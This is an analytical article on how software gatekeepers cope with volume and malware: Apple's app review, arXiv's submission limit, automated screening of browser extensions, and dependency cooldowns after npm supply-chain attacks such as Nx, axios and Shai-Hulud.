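At the 2025 volume, 500 reviewers would have about seven minutes per submission. Apple would need about 875 reviewers to keep the average at 12 minutes. However, its AI tools may save reviewers time on each app, so they could check more in seven minutes today than in 2020.

Apple could presumably afford more reviewers. At the trial, it resisted a proposal to review apps for sale outside its store, partly because thorough review might not keep up with the speed that developers expect. The judge was not persuaded, reasoning that Apple already reviewed every app in its store and could hire more reviewers if it chose to spend more.

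### What the gate stopped and missed

Of the 1.75 million submissions that Apple rejected in 2019, about 215,000 broke its privacy rules. Apple says that most rejections involve bugs or threats to users' privacy or security. But these totals overstate how many harmful apps Apple kept out, because they count submissions, not apps. A developer who fixes a bug only on the third submission adds two rejections.

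Apple also cited a 2018 breakdown of malware infections, in which iPhones accounted for 0.85%, Android devices for 47% and Windows computers for 36%. Those shares are not adjusted for how many devices of each kind people owned. They also do not separate the effect of review from that of the iPhone's operating system, which restricts what any app can do, reviewed or not. Epic argued that the operating system provides most of the protection and that app review adds little.

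The judge gave human review more credit than that. An operating system can ask a user for permission before an app opens their photos, but it can't tell that a supposed dating app is designed to hold the photos to ransom. A person who compares the app with its description might notice. The judge also accepted that some malware gets through, but called the error rate relatively small, based on testimony that it was around 15% in 2015. Whether 15% is small depends on which errors it includes, since wrongly rejecting a harmless game does much less damage than approving a fraudulent app.

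Epic listed some of the frauds, including a fake sequel to the game Minecraft that reached the top five paid apps in the United States in January 2016. Apple removed it, and three months later another fake Minecraft was second on the British chart for paid iPad apps. A quick human check ought to catch imitations of one of the best-known games in the world.

Human review can fail even after reviewers spot a problem. In a 2017 case, Apple twice rejected an app that claimed to scan for viruses. The developer submitted it again, and reviewers who did not know about the earlier rejections approved it. The app then charged users $99.99 a week for a service that did not exist. Giving reviewers more time per app might have helped, but showing them each app's history would also have helped and costs almost nothing.

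According to Epic, Apple's anti-fraud team compared app reviewers to airport security staff, "under pressure to move people through" and unable to stop sophisticated attackers. The team believed that Apple judged reviewers by how many apps they got through. If so, reviewers had an incentive to work quickly, much like programmers at a company that counts merged pull requests.

When asked at the trial about an approved app that involved a school shooting, Kosmynka replied that such mistakes mean Apple has to keep improving, and that without review the iPhone would be a dangerous "free for all". Epic's examples of frauds that passed review can't refute the second claim, because they don't show how many more there would have been without review.

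### Complaints about the gatekeeper

Developers also object that Apple's decisions are inconsistent. Apple responds that reviewers explain each rejection and that developers can appeal. According to iMore's *Apple says less than 1% of app rejections appealed by developers*, Apple told the court that developers appeal fewer than 1% of rejections and that the original decision usually stands. In 2019, that would have meant fewer than about 17,500 appeals.

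A low appeal rate could mean that most rejections are fair. It could also mean that developers found it quicker to change the app than to argue, or expected to lose. Having a second reviewer judge a sample of rejected apps without knowing the first decision would provide better evidence, because the result would not depend on which developers appeal.

A more serious objection is that Apple reviews apps that compete with its own apps and services. The hardest cases go to a board that has included senior executives. Epic quoted testimony from Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review, that apps competing with Apple's sometimes had trouble with the board and that Apple rejected Google Voice, a calling service, on "pretextual grounds". In another case, Apple left Tribe, a platform for multiplayer games, in the store for three years before hiding it in 2018 for being a store within a store.

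Apple maintains that strict review also benefits developers, because customers who trust the store buy more apps. It noted that Epic had celebrated when Apple rejected Fortcraft, a copy of Fortnite. Both accounts can be true, since a company can protect its customers from copycats and still use the same power against a rival. Shoemaker's testimony is hard to dismiss because he ran the process. Hiring more reviewers would not remove this conflict of interest, since they would still answer to the same executives.

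### Limiting submissions instead

A gatekeeper who can't or won't add reviewers can limit how much each person submits. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a repository where scientists post research papers that often have not yet been peer reviewed, adopted a limit of two papers a month per submitter. Volunteer moderators check the papers before they become public. Submissions had grown from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, names AI tools as one cause of the growth and describes the limit as a stopgap.

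arXiv received a record of about 42,000 papers in October despite its author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4% more than in September, slightly above the average monthly increase of about 3% over the previous two years. Submissions might have been higher without the cap, and one month is too short to judge its effect, but the moderators' load did not fall.

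A per-person limit affects only people who would otherwise exceed it. Suppose that 950 researchers submit one paper each in a month and another 50 submit five each, for a total of 1,200. A limit of two cuts the total by an eighth, to 1,050. If the number of researchers who submit then grows by 15%, the total rises above 1,200 again, even though everyone obeys the limit. If AI helps many people write one more paper each, rather than helping a few write dozens, a per-person limit will do little to reduce the total.

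The limit is also easy to get around. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. An app store with a similar rule would have to stop developers from opening extra accounts.

The limit stops one person from taking up a large share of the moderators' time, which is fairer to everyone else in the queue. But Boboris also wrote that arXiv wanted time to improve its moderation tools and procedures, and in October its moderators had more papers to handle than ever.

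## Automated review of browser extensions

A store that can't hire enough reviewers can give most of the work to software. Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025), in *It's not Easy*, built programs that examine a browser extension in less than a second, whereas checking one by hand took them between a few minutes and several hours. A store using software that fast is unlikely to run short of review capacity, so its users' safety depends mostly on what the software misses.

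### What extensions can do

With the right permissions, a browser extension can do things an ordinary website can't, such as read a user's browsing history, change what appears on web pages, intercept the data the browser sends, and save files to the computer. Ad blockers and password managers need some of these powers to work. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass) describes how malicious extensions have used such powers to steal passwords, insert adverts and spy on browsing. One extension, advertised as a screen recorder for privacy-conscious users, copied people's Facebook cookies (small files that can keep a person logged in) and sent them to an outside server every two days.

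Browsers install extension updates silently, and extensions usually keep their access when they update. According to WonderProxy's *Browser extensions update whenever they feel like it*, the most a developer can do is warn users that an update is about to happen. Zesiger, in *Are Browser Extensions Safe?*, points out that whoever controls an extension's next update also controls its access, so an extension can become harmful overnight if its owner sells it or someone hijacks it.

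In January 2026, Google removed the extension AI Sidebar with DeepSeek AI from its store for stealing users' conversations with AI models. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026) reports that company computers began receiving updates to the extension again in July. The first update was harmless and removed the code that stole data. Two weeks later, another update made the extension open a commission-paying link every time it updated.

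Updates outnumber new extensions in the Chrome Web Store. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) covers 902,532 versions of 366,617 extensions, collected from the store over four years. At least 59% of those versions were updates.

### From code to a score

Like Apple's screening tools, software that reviews extensions inspects the code and then runs it in isolation to prevent harm. It records which permissions the extension requests and which browser functions it uses. Moreno and colleagues built a tool that runs the code without a real browser. Whenever the extension requests part of a browser, the tool supplies a substitute and records the request.

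A second program turns these observations into a score. Rosenzweig and colleagues used a random forest, a set of decision trees trained on extensions known to be malicious or harmless. Each of their 300 trees voted on whether a new extension was malicious, and their best detector flagged the extension if at least 9.2% voted yes. They chose this threshold because it gave the smallest sum of two error rates, the share of malicious extensions missed and the share of harmless ones flagged.

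A store can block extensions with high risk scores, release those with low scores, and pass the doubtful cases to human reviewers. The reviewers then have to check only a small part of the submissions, but they see only what the software sends them.

### Google's early results

*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes WebEval, Google's automated review system. It reports that Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions in three years, nearly 10% of all extensions submitted. WebEval had a detection rate of 96.5%, and Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation. Fewer than 100 malicious extensions escaped immediate detection.

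Those few extensions infected over 50 million Chrome users, an average of more than half a million each. A store that missed only 1% of malicious extensions could still expose a huge number of people if those extensions became popular.

The detection rate, like Google's Bouncer figure for Android apps, leaves out anything malicious that nobody has recognised. The figures also come from Google's own staff and are over a decade old, so they are better evidence of what automated review achieved then than of how well Google's current system works.

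### The extensions that stayed

Two studies from 2024 examined what remained available in the Chrome Web Store. Moreno and colleagues visited the store daily from March 2020 to March 2024 and collected the labels Google attaches to extensions it has taken down. Their software converted each extension's permissions and function calls into text, used a language model to compare the texts, and grouped extensions that behaved alike. If Google had taken down any extension in a group for malware or breaking the store's rules, they treated the whole group as infringing.

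The study found 100,957 infringing extensions. Google had taken down 72% of them, their developers had withdrawn another 11%, and 17% were still available. Of the total, 86% were extremely similar to items that Google had already taken down. The study also found 663 publishers who still had a suspected infringing extension in the store after Google had taken down several of their others.

Removal was slow. Of the extensions that Google took down, it removed 4% within a week of release and 13% within a month, while 59% lasted more than a year. When Moreno and colleagues included extensions that were still available, the median survival time was 581 days overall and 282 days for malware alone.

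Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, found a similar delay without assuming that extensions similar to malicious ones were also malicious. They studied extensions that Google removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, Google removed them 380 days after their last update, and the harmful code may have been there before that update. These extensions had 280 million users, counting a person once for each extension. User ratings gave little warning, since the median rating of malicious extensions that had one was 4.997 out of 5.

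Hsu and colleagues also found nine screenshot extensions that shared an identical background script, the part that holds an extension's main logic. Google removed three of them for breaking its rules, on 20 January, 11 February and 17 March 2023, although none had changed during that time. A search for copies after the first removal could have led reviewers to the other two within a day.

Similar code does not prove that an extension is malicious. Hsu and colleagues found one group in which malicious and harmless extensions had identical code but different permissions. Moreno and colleagues' grouping method was right for 83.2% of the 220 pairs of extensions they tested, so their count of 17,021 suspected extensions still in the store is an estimate. A store could reasonably use similarity to decide which extensions a person should examine next, but not to remove extensions automatically.

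The long survival times also cover many minor offences. In the largest groups, 83% of the extensions replaced the page that opens in a new tab, usually with wallpaper. Google did not explicitly ban large sets of near-identical wallpaper extensions until June 2021. Moreno and colleagues counted from each version's release, so some extensions may appear to have gone uncaught for a year even though they broke no such rule for part of that time. Half of the infringing extensions that had left the store had 12 users or fewer.

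### Fast removals and long survival

WebEval's figure of 25 minutes and the 2024 studies' figures of months or years can both be accurate, because they describe different extensions. The WebEval figure covers everything Google detected, including extensions that disappeared almost at once. The 2024 studies relied on programs that checked the store once a day, which would rarely have recorded an extension that lasted 25 minutes and could never have recorded one that Google blocked before release.

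Suppose developers upload 1,000 malicious extensions, spread evenly over a day. The store removes 965 of them after 25 minutes each, and the other 35 stay up for a year. The store can truthfully report that the median malicious extension lasts 25 minutes. A researcher who checks once a day will see all 35 long-lasting extensions but only about 17 of the other 965, so the median lifetime in that sample will be a year. The 35 also account for over 99% of the total time that malicious extensions were available, so removing the other 965 in five minutes instead of 25 would cut the store's median to five minutes but barely reduce users' exposure.

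The studies also cover different periods and types of offence, so a comparison between them can't establish that Google's review got worse after 2015. They do show that the speed of removals is poor evidence of what the software misses.

Google said that fewer than 1% of installs from its store in 2024 contained malware, a figure Zesiger repeats, but this counts only malware that Google has recognised. One per cent is also a lot at this scale, since Hsu and colleagues put the store's active users at over 1.6 billion by adding up the users of every extension.

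Some of the unrecognised extensions gained users for years. BGR's *Cyberhackers Just Turned 150 Browser Extensions Into Viruses* describes a group that published the first of its more than 150 extensions in 2018 and gained nearly 4.3 million users over six years. Many of the extensions were still in the Chrome and Edge stores when the security company Koi exposed the group.

### False alarms per 1,000 submissions

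Automated review also flags harmless extensions, and people have to spend time clearing them. How much time this wastes depends heavily on how common malicious extensions are.

If the software detects 96.5% of malicious submissions, as WebEval did, and wrongly flags an assumed 1% of harmless ones, the results for every 1,000 submissions are as follows.

| | 10% malicious | 0.1% malicious |
|---|---|---|
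| Malicious submissions | 100 | 1 |
| Malicious and flagged | 96.5 | 0.965 |
| Malicious and missed | 3.5 | 0.035 |
| Harmless but flagged | 9 | 9.99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 9% |

If *p* is the malicious share of submissions, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but in the second a reviewer has to examine about 11 flagged extensions to find a malicious one. If the store automatically blocked every flagged submission, it would turn away about ten honest developers for each attacker. The first column resembles the store that Jagpal and colleagues described. The second may be closer to routine updates from established developers, where malicious versions are presumably much rarer.

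A store can reduce false alarms and shorten its reviewers' queue by acting only on higher scores, but it will then release more malware. When Rosenzweig and colleagues raised their threshold from 9.2% of the trees to 35%, false alarms fell from about 1% of harmless extensions to 0.05%, while detection fell from about 96% to 91%. At the higher threshold, about two-thirds of the flags in the second column would be correct, but in the first column the software would miss more than nine malicious extensions instead of 3.5.

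### When new extensions differ from old ones

In practice, the detection rate falls as extensions change, although the example treats it as fixed. Rosenzweig and colleagues trained and tested their detectors using 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malicious and 63,598 that they presumed harmless because they had stayed in the store for most of a year. One detector used the source code, another used metadata such as permissions and file counts, and a third used both. They first trained the detectors on a random 80% of the extensions and tested them on the rest. Each classified about 98% of those correctly.

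Splitting extensions randomly into training and test sets makes the test easier, because the detectors can learn from extensions of the same age as those they are tested on. A real store has to judge new submissions using older examples. When the researchers removed all malicious extensions from 2023 from the training data, the detectors missed most of that year's malware.

| Detector | Malware missed, before 2023 | Malware missed, 2023 |
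|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 4% | 54% |
| Source code | 6% | 79% |
| Both | 4% | 66% |

False alarms also became a problem. The detector that used both kinds of information was trained only on data from earlier years and tested on extensions from 2022. It caught about 52% of 402 malicious extensions and wrongly flagged about 4% of 14,056 harmless ones. That is roughly 210 correct flags and 510 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its flags were right.

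Some of this decline came from a change Google made. In late 2020 it introduced Manifest V3, a new extension format that restricts what code extensions can run. When the first extensions in this format arrived in 2021, the detector's training data contained no examples of it, and the detector caught only 16% of the malicious ones. The next year it caught 45% of malicious extensions in the new format and 83% of those in the old one. A store that changes its rules may therefore weaken its automated review until it has collected enough new examples, even if attackers change nothing else.

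Each month, the researchers took the 15 extensions that the detector had classified with the least confidence, added them to its training data with the correct labels, and retrained it. This clearly reduced its errors over 2022, whereas adding 15 random extensions a month often made it worse than no retraining. Checking 15 extensions by hand takes only a few days. But the experiment always used correct labels, while a real reviewer may mistake a new kind of malware for a harmless extension, and the detector would then learn that mistake.

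The detectors also struggled with extensions not already known to be malicious or benign. Rosenzweig and colleagues ran them on 35,462 extensions published or updated in 2023, and all three detectors flagged the same 1,131. In the laboratory, fewer than 2% of such unanimous flags had been false alarms. Google had already removed 28 of the 1,131 as malicious when the researchers checked another 200 by hand. They found 40 malicious extensions, 12 suspicious ones and nothing clearly wrong with the rest, about three-quarters of the 200. The 200 came from groups of similar extensions and were not a random sample, so the true false-alarm rate could be higher or lower.

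The tool was imperfect, but the 40 malicious extensions it found had 11 million users between them. The researchers reported them to Google in May 2024. By September 2025, 17 had left the store, developers had updated another 17, and six were unchanged.

These tests measure the researchers' detectors and not Google's, which may be better or have more data. The researchers also built their detectors using malicious extensions that Google had caught, so the detectors may miss the same kinds of malware that Google misses. When the team submitted its 7,140 known malicious extensions to VirusTotal, a service that combines over 70 security products, only 293 were flagged by even one product.

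### Clues from outside the code

Reviewers can also look for connections between extensions. Chaudhry and colleagues compared the Chrome Web Store with Microsoft's store for its Edge browser, using records from June 2022 to March 2025. Developers often publish the same extension in both stores. The researchers started with 6,000 matched pairs, looked for Edge extensions whose Chrome counterpart Google had at some point removed for malware, compared the code, and checked close matches by hand.

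The researchers confirmed 13 malicious extensions on Edge. Eleven, with almost 134,000 users, were still available at the end of the study, an average of 551 days after Google had removed the Chrome versions. In December 2025, they reported the seven that were still available and malicious. Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day.

That quick response suggests that Microsoft's reviewers could recognise these extensions once someone pointed them out. The missing step was to check whether another store had already removed them, which would take far less work than examining every extension from scratch. Eleven extensions are a small part of a store with nearly 28,000, but the researchers could find only pairs with similar names and descriptions, so they may have missed malicious pairs that were less alike.

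However, one store's removals are not always reliable evidence for another. For seven suspicious pairs, Chaudhry and colleagues could not confirm anything malicious in the Chrome version that Google removed. They also found 104 Chrome extensions that had returned to the store at some point despite a malware label. Hundreds of extensions sometimes came back within days of a mass removal. Their developers may have fixed them quickly, or Google may have reversed its decisions, in which case some of the removals were probably false alarms.

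The timing of extension updates is another kind of evidence. Olsson (2026), in *Time Is of the Essence*, used Chrome Web Store data from 2022 to 2025 to group extensions whose updates followed similar patterns over time. This uncovered a campaign of 146 extensions that sent users to harmful advertising. Sixty-five of them, with over two million users combined, were previously unreported. Update timing linked the whole group, which code, web domains and developers' names did not.

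Matching extensions by when they update requires a history of updates, so this method is better suited to finding harmful extensions after release than to judging a new one. Unrelated developers might also update at the same time, for instance when a browser change breaks their products, so a reviewer would still have to confirm each match. One successful discovery shows that update timing can reveal a hidden group, but it does not show how many groups the method would miss.

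### Mozilla moves human review after release

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, once had people review every extension in its store before release. Mozilla (2020) recalled that developers sometimes waited weeks or months before reviewers rejected their work. By the summer of 2017, most waits were much shorter. Mozilla's September 2017 *Add-ons Update* reported that 83% of the previous month's 2,490 reviews took fewer than five days and 13% took more than ten.

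Later that month, Mozilla's *Extension review wait times are about to get much shorter* (2017) announced that software would approve extensions built with a new, more restricted set of tools. Human reviewers would examine them after release, starting with those with the highest risk scores. Mozilla considered this safe enough because the new tools limited the damage an extension could do. Users no longer had to wait for human review, but any delay in that review now lengthened the exposure window for harmful extensions.

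Developers welcomed the change, and one was glad to escape three-week waits. Some users objected that human review had protected Firefox from the scandals in Chrome's store. Soon afterwards, a commenter reported that extensions approved by software were using people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Jorge Villalobos, who managed the store, replied that Mozilla had disabled the extensions but had no clear policy on mining yet. A human reviewer without a rule to apply might also have approved the extensions, so the incident is weak evidence against automated review.

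Mozilla never published a comparison of how much malware reached users before and after the switch. In October 2017, the next edition of Mozilla's *Add-ons Update* (2017) dropped its monthly queue figures because developers no longer had to wait long. Figures on the later human reviews would have been more useful than before, because they would have shown how long extensions stayed available with only a software check.

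Mozilla later removed extensions in batches. Sophos' *Mozilla bans Firefox extensions for executing remote code* describes one batch of 197, banned for breaking a rule against running code from outside the extension. One business software company had published 129 of them. Breaking that rule does not prove that the developer meant harm.

Mozilla kept human review before release for some extensions. Mozilla (2020) called it the most reliable way to check that an extension is safe, but said it had the resources to guarantee it for only a small number. It therefore created a list of Recommended Extensions, which had over 100 entries by 2020, and had people review every new version of each before publication. Mozilla also told developers that submissions for extensions with very many users would need human approval. This assigns scarce reviewers to the extensions where a mistake would affect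 the most people, although a malicious extension can gain many users before it qualifies for human review.

Only a small percentage of each day's submissions go to human reviewers, but even this queue has become difficult to manage. Mozilla's *Important update*, an undated notice about long manual review times, says that new versions contain more code, more people with little coding skill are writing extensions, and attacks have become more frequent. Mozilla is responding in part by improving its malware detection software, which also makes it more dependent on that software to decide which extensions a person should see.

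## Waiting before installing new npm packages

Mozilla's software at least checks an extension before Firefox users can install it. Until the summer of 2026, npm released new versions of packages without waiting for its own scan, so only the people installing them could add a delay. Some began to use a cooldown, a waiting period before installing a newly published version. Because a cooldown doesn't examine the code, it helps only if someone else finds the malware before the wait ends.

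### How one version reaches thousands of projects

Before new versions had to pass the scan, they could be installed worldwide within seconds, according to Nesbitt, who surveyed cooldown features across package managers (the programs that download packages). Many projects accept new versions automatically. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) explains that developers can specify one exact version of a package or allow any compatible version, which lets in future code that nobody on the project has seen. Most packages also depend on other packages, so a single application can contain hundreds or thousands that its developers never chose. The axios package has over 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it.

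Update bots speed up installation. GitHub's bot, Dependabot, looks for new versions and opens a pull request for each. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found that 56% of the schedules in Dependabot's settings files were daily, and that other automation merged about 8% of the bot's pull requests. A harmful version merged this way could enter a product without anyone reading it. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied used at least one package within a day of its release.

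### From publication to removal

In three large attacks of 2025 and 2026, the harmful versions stayed on npm for only a few hours.

| Packages attacked | First harmful version (UTC) | First alarm | Removal (UTC) | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | 26 August 2025, 22:32 | about 2 hours later | 02:44 the next day | 4 h 12 min |
| debug, chalk and others | 8 September 2025 | within 5 minutes | – | about 2 hours |
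| axios | 31 March 2026, 00:21 | about 40 minutes later | 03:15 | 2 h 54 min |

Nx is a tool for building software, with about six million installs a week. The times in the table come from Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, converted from US Eastern time. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* gives the same starting time. The Nx team's account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, also gives a total of four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, gives just over five. Datadog's account may explain the difference, since it adds an hour for revoking the attackers' access after the packages were removed.

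Six million installs a week is about 150,000 every four hours, though many of those would have been of older, safe versions. The attackers still collected over 2,000 passwords, keys and other secrets, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025).

Researchers believe some of those secrets made the next attack possible. Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread by publishing infected package versions from stolen accounts, appeared about three weeks later. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub learned of it on 14 September and removed over 500 packages. The worm kept publishing from newly stolen accounts, so the attack has no single start and end time to put in the table.

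Software from the security company Aikido detected the debug and chalk attack within five minutes, and the company disclosed it within the hour, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. But the harmful versions remained available for roughly two hours, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk*, and people downloaded them more than 2.5 million times. The attackers reportedly stole only about $500.

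The axios attack shows an even longer gap between detection and removal. The harmful versions installed a second package, which the attacker had published at 23:59 the night before. Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome* reports that a scanner run by the company Socket flagged that package within six minutes, before the first harmful version of axios existed. The rest of the timeline comes from a statement by axios's lead maintainer, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. Users began reporting the problem at about 01:00, but the attacker used the maintainer's stolen account to delete their reports. Another project member contacted npm at about 01:38, and npm removed the versions an hour and a half later. Endor Labs gives a slightly longer exposure window, about three and a half hours.

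Datadog says the axios attack was discovered about three hours after release, but according to the maintainer's timeline, that was when the release was removed. Faster removal could have saved more than two hours, while better detection alone would have saved less than one.

### When a wait protects

William Woodruff, a programmer, argued for cooldowns in November 2025. Woodruff examined ten attacks on package registries and found that eight lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of these attacks. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) also quotes Woodruff as saying that cooldowns are easy to set up and usually free.

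Ten attacks are a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, eight out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The sample also can't include attacks that nobody has discovered, which last the longest. The blogger insanitybit (2025) replied to Woodruff that cooldowns are easy but may not be a real solution to malicious packages.

The argument needs two conditions. Let *T* be the time from the publication of a harmful version until the registry removes it or the user's tools refuse it, and let *D* be the length of the cooldown. The wait protects a user if

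*T* < *D*,

and if *T* stays below *D* when the people who are waiting do not install the version. The second condition matters because those people might otherwise have been the ones to notice the problem.

Nx and axios both meet the first condition. Datadog calculates that a 12-hour cooldown would have blocked both attacks, and that leaves more than seven hours to spare. Axios meets the second condition more clearly, because a scanner had flagged the harmful package before any axios user could install it. For Nx, community members raised the first public alarm. They may have been early installers, in which case the attack would have been found later if everyone had waited.

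It is harder to judge whether a cooldown would have protected users from Shai-Hulud, because each infected version had its own publication time. A user with a seven-day cooldown was safe from a version only if GitHub removed it within seven days of publication. GitHub probably did so for versions published near or after 14 September, since by then it was removing infected packages and blocking uploads that contained known traces of the worm. It is less certain that GitHub removed versions published well before the alarm in time.

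### Free-riding on early installers

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait depend on others getting hacked first. Users who never set up a cooldown become unpaid testers for everyone else. Paterson accepts that waiting can be sensible for one person but considers it neither moral nor sustainable as advice for everyone.

According to a reply in the forum discussion *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, the wait gives maintainers whose accounts have been stolen time to warn people. It also gives security companies time to scan new packages, which they do without using them in a real product. The reply's author therefore thinks the wait has little to do with who installs first.

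Whether cooldowns are free-riding therefore depends on how people find malware. Suppose a harmful version would normally get 5,000 installations an hour, but some users wait seven days before installing it. In one case, scanners find the malware after two hours, however many users have installed it. In the other, nobody notices the malware until the version has been installed 10,000 times. If the registry removes the version as soon as anyone finds the malware, the results are as follows.

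| Share of users who wait | Harmful installations if scanners find it | Time to discovery if users find it | Harmful installations if users find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 2 hours | 10,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 20 hours | 10,000 |
| 99% | 100 | just over 7 days | 10,000 |

If scanners detect malicious versions, every person who waits reduces the total harm. But if detection depends on users installing those versions, cooldowns only change who is harmed, and Paterson is right. In the last row, about 1,600 of the harmful installations are by people who waited the full week, because too few others had installed the version to expose it.

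The debug and axios attacks resemble the scanner case in how they were detected, but not necessarily in how the harmful versions were removed. The harmful versions of axios stayed on npm after Socket's warning, and npm acted after someone from the project contacted it. If registries act because users complain, early installers still help get harmful versions removed in a way that scanners do not.

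The Shai-Hulud worm also weakens the charge that waiting is free-riding. It spread by stealing the accounts of maintainers who had run infected packages, so a maintainer who waited also protected everyone who used their packages, including people with no cooldown.

### Delayed security fixes

A cooldown also delays security fixes, as a slow review queue does. Willison considers this the one argument against cooldowns and recommends that users watch for security advisories, public notices about known vulnerabilities.

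Several tools now automatically let some urgent updates through while ordinary ones wait. Dependabot opens pull requests for security updates immediately, whatever cooldown applies to other updates. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts its cooldown when the version a project already uses has an advisory against it.

But they work only if someone has published an advisory. If a maintainer fixes a vulnerability without announcing it, the fix looks like an ordinary update, and the cooldown delays it like any other. Users must weigh a known delay in getting some fixes against the chance of installing a hijacked version. A shorter cooldown reduces the delay, and the attacks in the table suggest that a day or two provides much of the protection.

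### Attackers who can wait longer

Attackers can adapt by writing malware that does nothing until the usual cooldown has passed. Datadog expects this as cooldowns spread and says that code that does not run during installation takes longer to discover.

Some attackers were already going uncaught for years. On 6 October 2026, Arghire's *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* reported that a campaign called MALFEX had published eight malicious packages since August 2023. For any package from the campaign's first months, *T* was about three years, so a cooldown of seven days or even seven months would have made no difference. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reported that some of the eight had no published advisory, so tools that rely on advisories would have missed them.

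MALFEX was small, though. Axios averages 40,000 downloads about every four minutes. An attacker who hijacks a popular package already has users and doesn't need to persuade people to try a new one.

A study by the data company Databricks, published on 23 November 2026, measured this difference. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports that the researchers examined about 5,400 malicious packages published from December 2025 to October 2026. They counted a package only if their scanner detected it and another source, such as an advisory or a removal by npm, supported the finding. Nearly 400 of the packages, or about 7%, were legitimate ones that attackers had taken over, and these accounted for more than 99% of the recorded download exposure.

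This supports cooldowns, since hijacks of popular packages are the attacks that people tend to find quickly. Attackers had added or changed installation scripts in 78% of the hijacked versions, compared with 4% of the packages they had created themselves. Code that runs at installation gives itself away sooner. (npm version 12 blocks such scripts by default, which may push attackers towards slower methods.)

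But the 99% probably overstates how much malware people installed from hijacked packages. The researchers used monthly download figures recorded when they scanned each package. If those figures cover every version, a popular package counts at its full monthly total even if its harmful version was available for only three hours, or about 1/240 of a month. If every hijacked package had lasted three hours, dividing their downloads by 240 would reduce a 99% share to less than the 1% from other packages. A 99.9% share would still be about four times the 0.1% from other packages. The reported share, "more than 99%", is consistent with either result.

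The study also covers only malware that has been found, so it is little help in estimating how many campaigns like MALFEX are still running. It is a good guide to how many people a hijack can reach, and cooldowns help those people most.

### Who waits now

Tanaka and colleagues studied how projects used cooldowns while Dependabot still left them off by default. Among the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, they found 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Of these, 135 (about 9%) adopted a cooldown between July 2025, when cooldowns became generally available, and the end of April 2026. None had abandoned it entirely by the end of the study, although three dropped it temporarily.

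Adoption grew fastest in March and April 2026. The axios attack may explain some of April's increase, but it happened on March 31, so it can't explain much of March's.

The researchers could identify a motive for 92 of the adoptions. Security was a motive in 83 of those, and the only one in 75. Nearly half of the 92 followed a warning from a linter, a program that checks a project's settings for mistakes. Linter warnings may explain why 64% of the general delays were exactly seven days. One linter, zizmor, flags any delay shorter than seven days by default and can correct the setting automatically. Many maintainers may have accepted a tool's suggestion without working out how long they needed to wait.

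If so, defaults matter more than persuasion. In July 2026 GitHub gave Dependabot a three-day cooldown by default. Dependabot accounts for more than 65% of automated dependency management on GitHub, so the change probably affected far more projects than ten months of voluntary adoption had. Nesbitt lists several other tools that wait by default.

| Tool | Default wait | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
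| Dependabot | 3 days | Ordinary updates, but not security updates |
| Renovate, with its "best practices" settings | 3 days | npm packages |
| Snyk | 21 days, which users can't change | Automatic upgrade pull requests |
| VS Code, a code editor | 2 hours | Automatic updates of extensions, except from trusted publishers |

Waiting three days before installing new releases would have protected users from the compromised versions of Nx, debug and axios, but a two-hour wait would have been too short for Nx and axios. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the main JavaScript package managers, including npm's own, added cooldown settings that enforce such a wait.

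A bot's cooldown does not apply when a developer installs a package by hand. Paterson points out that a single command typed outside a project can bypass the project's settings and fetch a version that is minutes old. A cooldown therefore has to be set up correctly for each developer and each tool.

### Holding releases at the registry

Paterson would replace all these settings with one upload queue at the registry. A maintainer would publish a version as now, but the registry would hold it for several days before letting the public install it. During that time, scanners could examine it, anyone could see what had changed, and volunteers could choose to test it. The registry would also notify every maintainer of the package. In many attacks the real maintainers had not authorised the release, so a notice might be enough to stop it.

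A queue protects people who have never heard of cooldowns, and nobody has to be hacked before the malware is found. But it also prevents early users from finding malware, so it will not help against attacks that only show up in use. Paterson's idea of volunteer testers would reduce this problem if enough people volunteered.

The precedent is Debian, a version of Linux that has run a queue for decades. Its packages wait 2 to 10 days before entering a collection called "testing". But Nesbitt explains that they first enter another collection, "unstable", which some people install. Debian therefore still has early installers, but they chose that role.

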